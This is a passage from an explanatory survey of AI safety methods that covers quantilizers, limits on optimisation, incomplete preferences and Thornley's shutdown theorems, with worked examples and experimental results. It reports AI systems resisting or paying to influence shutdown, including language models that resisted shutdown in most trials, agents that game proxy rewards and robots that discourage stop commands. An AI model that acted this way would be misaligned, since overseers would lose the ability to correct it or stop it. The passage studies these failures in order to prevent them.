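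Better evidence can solve the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a corrupt state's high reward. Suppose instead that in each of two rooms the agent receives reports about the rewards in both, and that at most one room gives false reports. If the reports from both rooms give 0 for the first room and 1 for the second, those values must be correct, because otherwise both rooms would be giving false reports. An agent that receives the same values, but only for the room it is in, cannot rule out that both rooms are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

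In general, the agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward from a safe state, or from more than 2m states, because most of those observations must then be correct. Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human values, or careful human evaluations in the laboratory, could meet this condition. Assistance games often would not, because the agent sees only what the human does in the current state and may misperceive it.

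Without such a cross-check, the remaining approach relies on a mild form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. In the mild form, the proxy remains useful as long as nobody optimises it too hard. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four ways proxies fail and argues that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. The last is manipulation of the proxy by intelligent agents, so tests on weak systems are unlikely to reveal it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that under strong optimisation, the developer's true utility plausibly falls as the proxy rises, and calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

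### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to limit optimisation in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the resulting agent as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution of actions π₀, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q of the distribution:

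- An action above the cut-off has probability Q(a) = π₀(a) / q.
- The action at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains.
- Actions below the cut-off have probability 0.

Suppose a human cook makes soup 60 per cent of the time, fish 30 per cent and steak 10 per cent, and the proxy ranks steak first and soup last. At q = 0.2, the quantilizer makes steak half the time and fish the other half. At q = 1 it copies the human, and at q = 0.1 or below it always makes steak.

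The safety guarantee follows from the definition. No action's probability exceeds π₀(a)/q, including that of the action at the cut-off, whose share would be exactly π₀(a)/q if all of it fitted into the top fraction. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over the actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or that it exists.

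The quantilizer also has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy with this guarantee. If the cost is 1 for a single action a and 0 for all others, a policy that satisfies the inequality can take a with probability at most π₀(a)/q. The same argument applies to every action, so each has a cap. The best policy under these caps gives the highest-ranked action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

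Suppose a human would take some harmful action once in 10,000 times, and the proxy ranks it first. A maximiser takes it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most 1 per cent of the time, and one with q = 0.1 at most 0.1 per cent. With q = 0.0001 the cap rises to 100 per cent, so it no longer gives any protection.

The right q depends on how much hidden cost the trusted distribution carries. If its average is at most k, the quantilizer's true reward is on average at least its proxy reward minus k/q. Let the proxy rewards of human actions be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the quantilizer's average proxy reward is 1 − q/2, and let k be 0.005. The guaranteed true reward is then

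1 − q/2 − 0.005/q

The guaranteed reward is highest at q = 0.1, where it is 0.90. Copying the human guarantees only 0.495. Setting q = 0.01 guarantees the same amount, because the added possible harm cancels the gain in proxy reward. With the best q, the quantilizer follows a worst-case rule over a very long list of candidates, which contains every reward equal to the proxy minus a harm that averages at most k under π₀.

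Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines the assumptions this argument relies on. One is that people's ordinary behaviour does little hidden harm. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

The other requirement is a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action. Suppose a human takes two actions equally often, and the proxy leaves out a benefit of 1,000 from one and a loss of 1,000 from the other. The human's behaviour is harmless on average. But if the proxy ranks the second action slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes it and loses 1,000. Carey proves that when the proxy can underrate actions by any amount but overrate them only by a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes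 from pure maximising or pure imitation, never from a compromise between the two. If neither kind of error has a limit, only imitation has a guarantee. Quantilizers therefore suit proxies that err by overrating actions, as the boat-racing score did.

### The bound over many steps

A quantilizer that chooses afresh at every step loses much of this protection. A human who takes the harmful action once in 10,000 times has a 1 per cent chance of taking it at least once in 100 choices, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has up to a 63 per cent chance. The expected number of harmful actions is still at most 100 times the human's, so the bound still holds when the total harm is the sum of the harms from each action.

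A quantilizer's protection fails for harms that require a particular sequence of actions. Each step can multiply the sequence's probability by up to 1/q, so T steps can multiply it by up to (1/q)ᵀ. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and a human would take each one independently one time in ten. The human would complete the plan once in ten billion tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 at every step can complete it every time, although no single step looks unusual.

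One remedy is to quantilize over whole plans. With q = 0.1, the probability of the harmful plan is at most one in a billion. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and the agent must evaluate each plan to the end. Another remedy is to make every step less selective. To keep the overall factor at 100 over 100 steps, q must be about 0.955 at each step, so the agent discards only the worst 4.5 per cent of what a human might do next.

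### Early experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested a variant that explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. In an easy environment with n suspect states and no safe ones, at least (1 − δ)n states qualify and at most m are corrupt. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

δ × (1 − m / ((1 − δ)n))

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the best δ is about 0.97, and the agent loses at most 0.06 per step.

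Randomising over states can protect an agent better than randomising over actions. Suppose one of 100 actions leads to an honest state, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that randomises over actions, as an entropy bonus encourages, almost always ends up in the corrupt state, whereas one that chooses at random between the two states reaches the honest one half the time.

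In their experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs:

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (a standard maximiser) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
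| Q-learning with softmax choice | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With several goal tiles, the results are close to those of a random choice among the rewarding tiles. With one goal tile, an even choice between it and the corrupt tile would average 0.45, so the programmed agents must have ended up on the corrupt tile more often than their definition implies. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed on it. The theorem doesn't cover this grid, because high rewards are rare on it.

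Carey's experiments used human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, when the real task was to get over a hill quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward instead of for hopping. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. For each task, Carey trained small networks to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations.

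The maximisers gamed the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure. But the quantilizers seldom beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations. The one with q = 0.01 clearly did so in Hopper, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in Video Pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since 1 per cent of the 3,835 Hopper demonstrations is 38, and 1 per cent of the 380 pinball games is about 4. These small tests with old methods support staying near human behaviour more than the particular way a quantilizer departs from it.

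### Staying close to a human policy

A more common method lets an agent maximise its proxy while limiting or penalising KL(π, π₀), the divergence from a reference policy. A quantilizer also keeps this divergence limited, to at most log(1/q), because it multiplies no action's probability by more than 1/q. But limiting the divergence does not cap each action's probability in the same way, because the divergence is an average and one action can account for most of it. Suppose the reference policy takes a harmful action one time in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the divergence limit is log 100, or about 4.6, and a policy within that limit can take the harmful action 57 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the quantilizer.

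A further problem is that the reference policy is usually a learned imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies imitators that predict human behaviour by Bayes' rule. In an unfamiliar situation, such an imitator may give some probability to an action that people would never take, because it has not yet learned that they never would. If that probability is one in 1,000, an agent can take the action for certain and use up only log 1,000, or about 6.9, of the permitted divergence. The paper summarises the resulting rule as a ban on doing anything the imitator knows people would never do.

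The paper recommends a stricter rule, "Don't do anything I might never do". A pessimistic imitator uses several plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model assigns an action zero probability, any policy that might take that action has infinite divergence from the imitator. The paper proves that staying close to the imitator restricts an agent at least as much as staying close to the human demonstrator would, provided the imitator includes enough models.

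The lowest probabilities that the models give each action can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with probability equal to the remainder. Suppose one model predicts that the human will certainly turn left and another predicts a certain right turn. Both turns then have probability 0, so no policy is close to the imitator and the agent has to ask. According to the paper, people may have to remain available indefinitely, as with the mentors of the cautious agents described earlier.

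### Aiming for a target level

A *satisficer* accepts any option whose expected reward reaches some threshold. MIRI presents quantilization as a way to make this old idea precise, and points out a weakness in the original. A satisficer may still maximise, or build a maximiser to do its work, because maximising is an effective way to pass a threshold.

An aspiration-based agent tries to make its expected total equal to a target. It first calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could achieve from each state. It could reach any target between them by mixing the best and worst policies in the right proportions, but that could be disastrous. For example, an agent told to restore the average global temperature of 1800 could hit the target in expectation by choosing at random between an ice age and runaway warming.

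A better procedure sets a new target after every step. For example, a taxi driver wants to earn 200 in a shift. Driving to the airport leads to an expected total between 150 and 350, depending on what the driver does later, so 200 is a quarter of the way up the range. The airport is equally likely to be busy, which changes the range to 200 to 440, or quiet, which changes it to 100 to 260. A quarter of the way up these ranges gives new targets of 260 and 140, which average 200. If no single action has a range that includes the target, the agent randomises between one whose range is below it and one whose range is above it. If the agent keeps resetting its target this way until the task ends, it meets the original target in expectation, provided that its model of the world is correct.

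Usually only a few policies achieve a maximum, but many achieve a moderate target, so designers can choose ones that are also predictable or that change little in the world. Most of the safety has to come from these additional criteria, because a policy can meet the target and still cause the ice age. Unlike a quantilizer, such an agent doesn't need a trusted distribution of actions, but its designers have to specify what makes a plan safe.

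### Objections and replies

One objection is that a quantilizer is only a maximiser limited to short messages. If plans are drawn from the trusted distribution and numbered, the first 1/q or so probably include one from the top fraction q, and writing down its number takes about log₂(1/q) bits. A maximiser restricted to messages of that length can therefore match the quantilizer's proxy reward. The length is about 7 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q = one in a million. On this view, if short messages are not enough reason to trust a powerful maximiser, people should not trust the quantilizer either.

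The comparison is fair for a distribution that favours short computer programs, since a short program can be dangerous. The comparison is less worrying when the plans come from people. An agent that draws 100 human plans and carries out the best one is at most 100 times as likely as a human to carry out any given plan, the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The objection becomes stronger as q shrinks, because the best of a billion plans may be one that no human would knowingly choose.

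A second objection comes from research on power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers a game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A maximiser survives in four of them. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 survives for certain in two and has an even chance in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive. An agent that *minimises* utility also survives in four.

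Turner and Tadepalli prove that this pattern holds for any decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then for any assignment of utilities to outcomes, at least n times as many rearrangements of those utilities lead the agent to favour the larger set as the smaller one. Staying alive and gaining resources keep more outcomes within reach, so most goals lead agents to favour them, even agents that do not optimise hard.

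For quantilizers, however, the proof assumes that every option is equally likely under the trusted distribution. Suppose instead that the ghost has a probability of 98 per cent under that distribution and each fruit has 1 per cent. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then survives at most 4 per cent of the time, whatever the utilities. MIRI similarly points out that a quantilizer is unlikely to seize resources if doing so is rare under its trusted distribution. The theorem also need not apply to an aspiration-based agent that chooses among plans by criteria other than expected utility.

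This reply depends on finding a suitable trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* says quantilization lets designers specify a safe class of actions without trusting any individual action in it, but asks where such a distribution would come from. Records of human behaviour are the natural source, yet a very accurate model of one person may predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer nothing to choose between. A less accurate model leaves more choice, but some of the extra actions reflect the model's errors rather than anything people do.

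*Embedded Agency* also notes that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI's answer is that handing decisions to a maximiser may be rare under the trusted distribution. That is plausible for a distribution based on cooks, but less so for one based on programmers, who write optimising software every day. It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer. Sampling many plans and ranking them works when q is moderate, but a comment below Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

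In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind objects to limited optimisation mainly because it expects the method to reduce performance significantly. The method restricts an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where the proxy is sound, and Google DeepMind does not expect the benefits to justify the lost performance.

How much performance a quantilizer gives up depends on the task. When proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages 0.995. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues think a quantilizer could give up that much of the score and choose from a wide range of winning routes. But suppose one plan in a million is worth 1,000 and no other is worth more than 1. The same quantilizer picks that plan at most once in 10,000 attempts, which adds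 at most 0.1 to its average. A new drug or a mathematical proof may be a plan of this kind, and a quantilizer is just as unlikely to pick it as to pick an equally rare way of cheating.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes limiting how far ahead an agent optimises as more promising. In myopic training, outcomes beyond a fixed time limit don't affect what the agent learns. The paper cites experiments in which this method, combined with approval feedback, prevented language-model agents from learning to cheat over several steps. The method also lowers performance, and the paper recommends more experiments to find out whether developers can make it competitive.

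## Agents that leave some options unranked or rank some goals first

A quantilizer has a single proxy reward that it cannot fully trust. Another agent may have several rewards that all deserve weight. If it lacks either probabilities for them or a common scale, it cannot compute a mean reward to maximise.

### Preference by unanimity

One solution is for the agent to keep a set of rewards and prefer one option to another only if it is better under all of them. These preferences are incomplete, meaning they leave some pairs of options unranked. In the three-action example, steak scores 10 under R1 and 0 under R2, fish scores 0 and 10, and soup scores 6 under both. Each dish is better than each of the others under one reward and worse under the other, so the cook ranks no pair and rules out none of the dishes.

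This rule needs no common scale. Doubling every payment under R2 made the cook who maximised the mean reward switch from soup to fish, but it changes nothing here. A set of rewards can also represent two dishes as unranked rather than equally good, which a probability distribution cannot. Whatever the probabilities, the mean reward either ranks two dishes or makes them exactly equal, and the smallest improvement breaks a tie. If R1 has probability 0.6, steak and soup are both worth 6, and a soup that pays 6.1 is better. Under unanimity, soup has to pay more than 10 before it beats steak. A soup that pays 9 is better than one that pays 7, yet both remain unranked against steak. Decision theorists call such an improvement a sweetening, and use it to tell unranked options from equally good ones.

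Unanimity only eliminates options, so the agent still has to choose among the rest. Choosing at random can be a mistake. A cook who makes each dish a third of the time expects 5.33 under either reward, while soup gives 6 under both. The random policy is therefore strictly dominated, even though the cook is permitted to make any of the three dishes.

Benavoli and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, which permits only options that are best under at least one reward. It permits steak and fish but rejects soup. They cite research suggesting that people often choose in two stages, first discarding inferior options and then applying another criterion, often with some randomness. The worst-case rule could serve as that criterion, and it would select soup if the first stage had kept it. But it compares rewards under R1 with rewards under R2, so it again requires a common scale.

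### Thornley's shutdown theorems

AI safety researchers have taken an interest in incomplete preferences largely because of three theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The theorems concern the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Suppose the agent values the outcome of staying on at 10 and the outcome of shutting down at 4. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 0.5 and the expected value is 7. Interfering could lower that chance to 0.1 and raise the expected value to 9.4, so the agent interferes. If the two values were reversed, it would try to get someone to press the button.

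*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the theorem's six assumptions. The agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. It prefers a higher chance of a better result, and it does not mind shifting probability between results it considers equal. It plans by predicting its own later choices. It cares about interference with the button only for its consequences.

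The agent leaves the button alone if it has no preference between staying on and shutting down. The second theorem shows why this is hard to arrange for a useful agent with complete preferences. Such an agent can lack a preference only if the two prospects are exactly equal in value. If both are worth 10 and a new task raises the value of staying on to 11, the agent wants to stay on. A useful agent has to distinguish between many such outcomes, so it will seldom be indifferent. Armstrong and O'Rourke's compensatory rewards are meant to restore the tie each time. The third theorem shows that a patient agent may accept a loss now to control the button later.

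Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, yet drop it when told to. An agent could likewise conclude from a request that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game, or it might care about respecting the request itself. Thorstad cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which 13 language models were told partway through a list of mathematics problems that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

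The objection is sound for an agent that cares about what people want and interprets them correctly. Thorstad adds that an agent would have to be much worse than imperfectly aligned to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. But Thornley wants a safeguard that works even if training has given the agent the wrong goals, and such an agent may learn from a request only that someone is about to stop it.

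### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences over trajectories, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it would rather collect three coins than two before shutting down at step 8, but it has no preference between collecting three coins with shutdown at step 8 and collecting two with shutdown at step 4.

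A set of rewards can represent this pattern. Let each reward be

coins collected + b(length)

where b gives a bonus to each length, and include one reward for every possible b. All these rewards agree about two trajectories of the same length, because the bonus cancels. For different lengths, some bonuses favour the longer trajectory and others the shorter. Randomising between lengths also avoids the mistake of the cook who chose dishes at random. Some choice of b makes the best trajectories of each length exactly equal, and under that reward no policy does better than randomising among them.

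Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This raises the worry that the agent will choose at random whether to resist shutdown. They answer that a capable agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run. Resisting might give it a 1 per cent chance of shutting down at the first step and a 99 per cent chance at the second, while complying might reverse those chances. Both actions leave both lengths possible, so the agent compares what it could achieve at each length.

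They argue that a capable agent will not give up anything to shift probability between outcomes it leaves unranked. Someone who is happy to let a wheel choose their ice-cream flavour has no reason to bribe the server to bias the wheel. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses up some time, energy or computing power, so for each possible length of time before shutdown, the agent would do at least as well by complying, and for some length it would do better. An agent that won't give up anything to shift probability between these lengths therefore complies.

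Unanimity over the set of rewards does not produce this refusal by itself, because a large enough bonus for long trajectories favours resisting. The extra argument compares whole policies. Suppose an agent faces two situations equally often. In one, it chooses freely between a short and a long trajectory, and picks each with probability 0.5. In the other, the chance of a long trajectory is 0.4, but the agent can pay one coin to raise it to 0.6. If it always pays, its overall chance of a long trajectory is 0.55. It would have the same overall chance if it never paid and picked the long trajectory with probability 0.7 in the first situation. Provided that each length otherwise yields the same number of coins in both situations, never paying earns half a coin more on average, however large the bonus b is.

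Thornley and colleagues prove a general version of this result and expect training to discourage such waste. But the proof requires the agent to face both kinds of situation. If the agent can choose between lengths without giving anything up only during training, then an agent that gives something up to survive after deployment could not get the same result by giving up less. Its behaviour then depends on whether the habit of not making such sacrifices carries over from training.

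They also prove, under further assumptions, that the agent has no preference between prospects whose possible lengths overlap only partly. One might expect it to prefer a prospect that is better in most cases and never worse. Here are six prospects with three equally likely cases, each giving the money earned and the length of the trajectory:

| Prospect | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
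| A | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 |
| B | $2, length 1 | $2, length 1 | $5, length 2 |
| C | $1, length 1 | $4, length 2 | $4, length 2 |
| D | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 |
| E | $5, length 1 | $2, length 2 | $2, length 2 |
| F | $4, length 1 | $4, length 1 | $1, length 2 |

Each prospect beats the next in two cases. In the remaining case the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference there. F also beats A in this way, so the agent's preferences would form a cycle.

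### Training agents to be neutral about length

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small gridworlds. In their main example, an episode lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, or one worth 3 with the extra time.

Their reward scheme groups 64 episodes in the same gridworld into a series. The reward for a coin of value c in episode i is

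λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier episodes in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at this length. The base λ is 0.9. The exponent measures how far this length has exceeded its equal share of the earlier episodes. If 8 of the first 10 episodes were long and 2 were short, the reward for the next episode is multiplied by 0.73 if it is long and by 1.37 if it is short.

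The agent cannot tell which episode of the series it is in, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose every length with equal probability and collect as much as possible at each length. As with Eysenbach and Levine's agent that could not remember its failures, randomising helps only because the agent has no access to the history.

They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, in bits, so the maximum for two lengths is 1. Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. They compared ten agents trained in this way with ten trained on a conventional reward:

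| | Conventional reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of pressing the button | Near 1 | Near 0.5 |
| Neutrality | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Usefulness | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Both kinds of agent learned about equally fast, and the results were similar in eight other gridworlds. In one, pressing the button gave access only to a coin worth 1, while a coin worth 3 was available without pressing it. The new agents still chose at random between the two. The experiments also showed insensitivity to sweetening: agents always chose a long trajectory with a coin worth 2 over a long one with a coin worth 1, but chose at random between either of these and a short trajectory with a coin worth 1. But each gridworld had its own agents, so no single agent showed the whole pattern.

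A designer may not know m, the most that an agent could collect at each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore also trained agents without dividing by m. One length offered a coin worth 1, and the other a coin whose value they varied. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when that value was between 0.1 and 10. This standard is loose, because an agent that chooses the same length 89 per cent of the time still has a neutrality of 0.5.

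Thorstad's main objection is that the measure of usefulness misses a large loss. In the main example, the new agents collect about 2.5 on average, compared with 3 for conventional agents, and the gap grows without limit if the extra time gives access to more coins. Thorstad compares the reasoning to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to prison, you will be richer if you haven't paid. That argument ignores how not paying affects whether you go to prison. The comparison is apt, but the agent is meant to ignore how its actions affect its own survival. The loss is acceptable if people decide how long the agent runs, and more serious if the agent has to keep itself running to do its job.

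Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the scheme to neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. On gridworlds reserved for testing, agents trained under the scheme scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on usefulness than agents trained on an ordinary reward, depending on the learning algorithm. They also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them in an unfamiliar setting where the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Qwen's average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen and from 0.53 to zero for Llama.

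These are large reductions, but a neutral agent should never pay for such influence. If paying is seldom a model's most likely choice but the model still pays 30 per cent of the time, it may have learned to randomise in general, including where the theory requires it to always refuse.

Language models may also be bad at producing the required randomness. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that they fail to sample correctly from fairly simple distributions, even though leading models can convert samples from one standard distribution into another. For example, models that write multiple-choice questions favour "C" as the correct answer. Cullen and colleagues' language models reached nearly maximal neutrality, so training can overcome this problem, at least on tasks like those the models were trained on.

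### The money-pump objection

A classic argument against incomplete preferences is that they allow an agent to trade its way to a loss. Suppose a cook who uses unanimity has an order for steak, which scores 10 under R1 and 0 under R2. A trader offers to exchange it for fish, which is unranked against steak, so the cook may accept. The trader then offers to exchange the fish for a steak that scores 9 under R1 and −1 under R2. This steak is also unranked against fish, so the cook may accept again and end up with a steak that is worse than the original under both rewards. If the cook tosses a fair coin at each offer, both trades go through one time in four.

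One reply is that the cook can avoid the loss by remembering what it has given up. Thornley and Sami Petersen have proposed rules for making a series of choices with incomplete preferences. A simple rule of this kind is never to accept an option worse than one the agent has already given up. The cook may still exchange the steak for fish but must then refuse the inferior steak. A cook that knows the offers in advance can instead choose a plan for the whole series, rejecting any that ends with the inferior steak.

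These rules can bring back some of the preferences the designers wanted to remove. Suppose an agent gives up a short trajectory with two coins for a long one with one coin, and someone then offers it a short trajectory with one coin. The new offer is worse than the short trajectory it gave up, so the memory rule forbids the exchange. The agent now always keeps the long trajectory, which counts as a preference for it under the behavioural definition. How much this matters depends on how often an agent passes up a good chance to shut down and later gets a worse one.

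Thornley and colleagues cannot dismiss these arguments, because their own case for neutrality assumes that training pushes agents away from dominated policies. They need an agent that avoids such policies and still leaves lengths unranked. The memory rule shows that such an agent is possible when the set of exchanges is known, but it does not show that ordinary training would produce the rule instead of a complete ranking.

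### People forced to choose

The people an agent learns from may also have incomplete preferences. Developers usually collect preference data by asking someone which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they cannot compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing a choice in this way can make a rational person look error-prone.

They suppose that the person has two utilities and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. The weight varies a little from one occasion to the next, around an average t. Let d₁ and d₂ be the advantages of option x over option y under the two utilities. The chance that the person chooses x is then approximately

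Φ((t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and τ is the standard deviation of the weight. For steak against soup, d₁ is 4 and d₂ is −6. If t is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the formula gives Φ(−1), so the person chooses steak about 16 per cent of the time. If one soup pays 1 more than another under both rewards, d₁ and d₂ are equal and the person always chooses the better soup. The apparent errors are largest where the two utilities conflict most.

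A robot that assumes a person has a single utility will treat their occasional choice of steak as a mistake. In Benavoli and colleagues' signalling game, a robot that is certain of the person's utility never defers to someone who makes mistakes, so forcing people to choose between options they can't compare can remove the robot's reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people report that two options are incomparable, and learning several utilities from the answers. In a simulation with 100 choices among 60 options, they recovered two hidden utilities, but not their scales.

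Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never dominated when some options are unranked, but this doesn't show that the robot must defer. Suppose the robot proposes replacing soup with steak, and the person finds the two incomparable. The model assumes that the person then keeps the soup, so deferring leads to soup and acting at once leads to steak. The robot has no preference between these results, so it may act without asking. The case for deference therefore depends heavily on an extra assumption that an undecided robot takes no action.

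### Giving one goal strict priority

For shutdown commands, Benavoli and colleagues propose a complete ranking in which one goal always comes first. They describe each act by whether the robot shuts down and how it performs its task. They require the values of shutdown and the task to be independent of each other, so that the two can be added together.

No fixed value for shutting down can make the robot obey both a command to shut down and a command to stay on. Let s be the value of shutting down minus the value of staying on, and let d be the largest difference that the choice of task can make. The robot reliably shuts down on command only if s is greater than d, and reliably stays on when told to only if −s is greater than d. These conditions cannot both be true, because d is never negative. The value of shutting down therefore has to depend on the command, for example through a bonus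 for doing what the person has asked.

If each dish is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough to make the robot give up one dish. It is not enough for three dishes, which could be worth 30, and no finite bonus is enough for every possible number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make all obedient acts equally good, so the robot would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

Benavoli and colleagues instead give each act a pair of numbers, one for obedience and one for the task. The robot compares acts on obedience first and considers the task only if they tie. Decision theorists call this a lexicographic utility, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. A probability distribution over ordinary rewards cannot express such a ranking, because it gives every reward a finite weight, so a large enough gain under one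 reward can outweigh a loss under another.

The difference also matters for a single task when outcomes are uncertain. With a bonus of 1,000 for obedience, a robot will accept up to a 1 in 100 chance of disobeying to gain 10. A lexicographic robot will not make that trade. But if it maximises its expected obedience first, it will give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of disobeying by one in a trillion. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the rule "do not kill", which could stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee. They think a shutdown command avoids much of this problem, because the command is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

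Their model also treats the command as fixed, but in practice a robot may be able to influence whether anyone issues it. The robot earns the same score for obedience whichever command it obeys, so it prefers the command that lets it score higher on the task. If it can earn 10 when nobody tells it to stop and 0 when somebody does, it has a reason to keep people from giving the order, so the first theorem's incentive returns before the command is given.

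Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a longer list of values. The agent has five separate utility functions, in order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact on the world, and doing its task. Unlike Carey's faulty robots, this agent has a reason to protect the switch, because the second value rewards it for doing so.

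Nayebi combines the five values in a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that lower-ranked values cannot outweigh higher-ranked ones. This is possible because the task reward is bounded. Nayebi also allows for errors in learning the values and in planning, and proves an upper bound on the probability that the agent violates a safety property. The guarantee still depends on learning each value accurately enough, and the values ranked below a highly ranked value cannot outweigh a mistake in it.

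### Voting between rewards

An agent may have a probability for each candidate reward but no common scale on which to compare the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) studies this case with ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, in place of candidate rewards. The theories vote on what the agent does, and each vote is weighted by the theory's probability.

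One method, called Nash voting, gives every theory the same voting budget and learns to spend each budget strategically, so votes can be saved for the decisions that matter most under that theory. A theory's influence does not depend on the unit used to measure its value. But the method can pass over a compromise such as soup, which ranks first under neither reward.

Their other method, variance voting, puts the rewards on a common scale by giving them equal spread. For a single choice, the agent subtracts each reward's average over the available actions and divides by its standard deviation. When the rewards are equally likely, the weighted votes for steak, fish and soup are −0.08, −0.08 and 0.16, so the cook makes soup. Doubling R2 also doubles its standard deviation, so the votes stay the same. A probability distribution over rewards includes no such procedure for setting their scales.

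With this procedure, the choice depends on which options are available. Suppose the menu gains a fourth dish that scores −50 under R1 and 5 under R2. It is worse than soup under both rewards, so nobody should choose it. But adding it widens the spread of R1, so the differences between the other dishes under R1 count for less. Fish now gets 0.84 and soup 0.40, so the cook switches to fish. An agent maximising the mean of the original rewards would still make soup.

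## Which agents these models can describe and which they leave out

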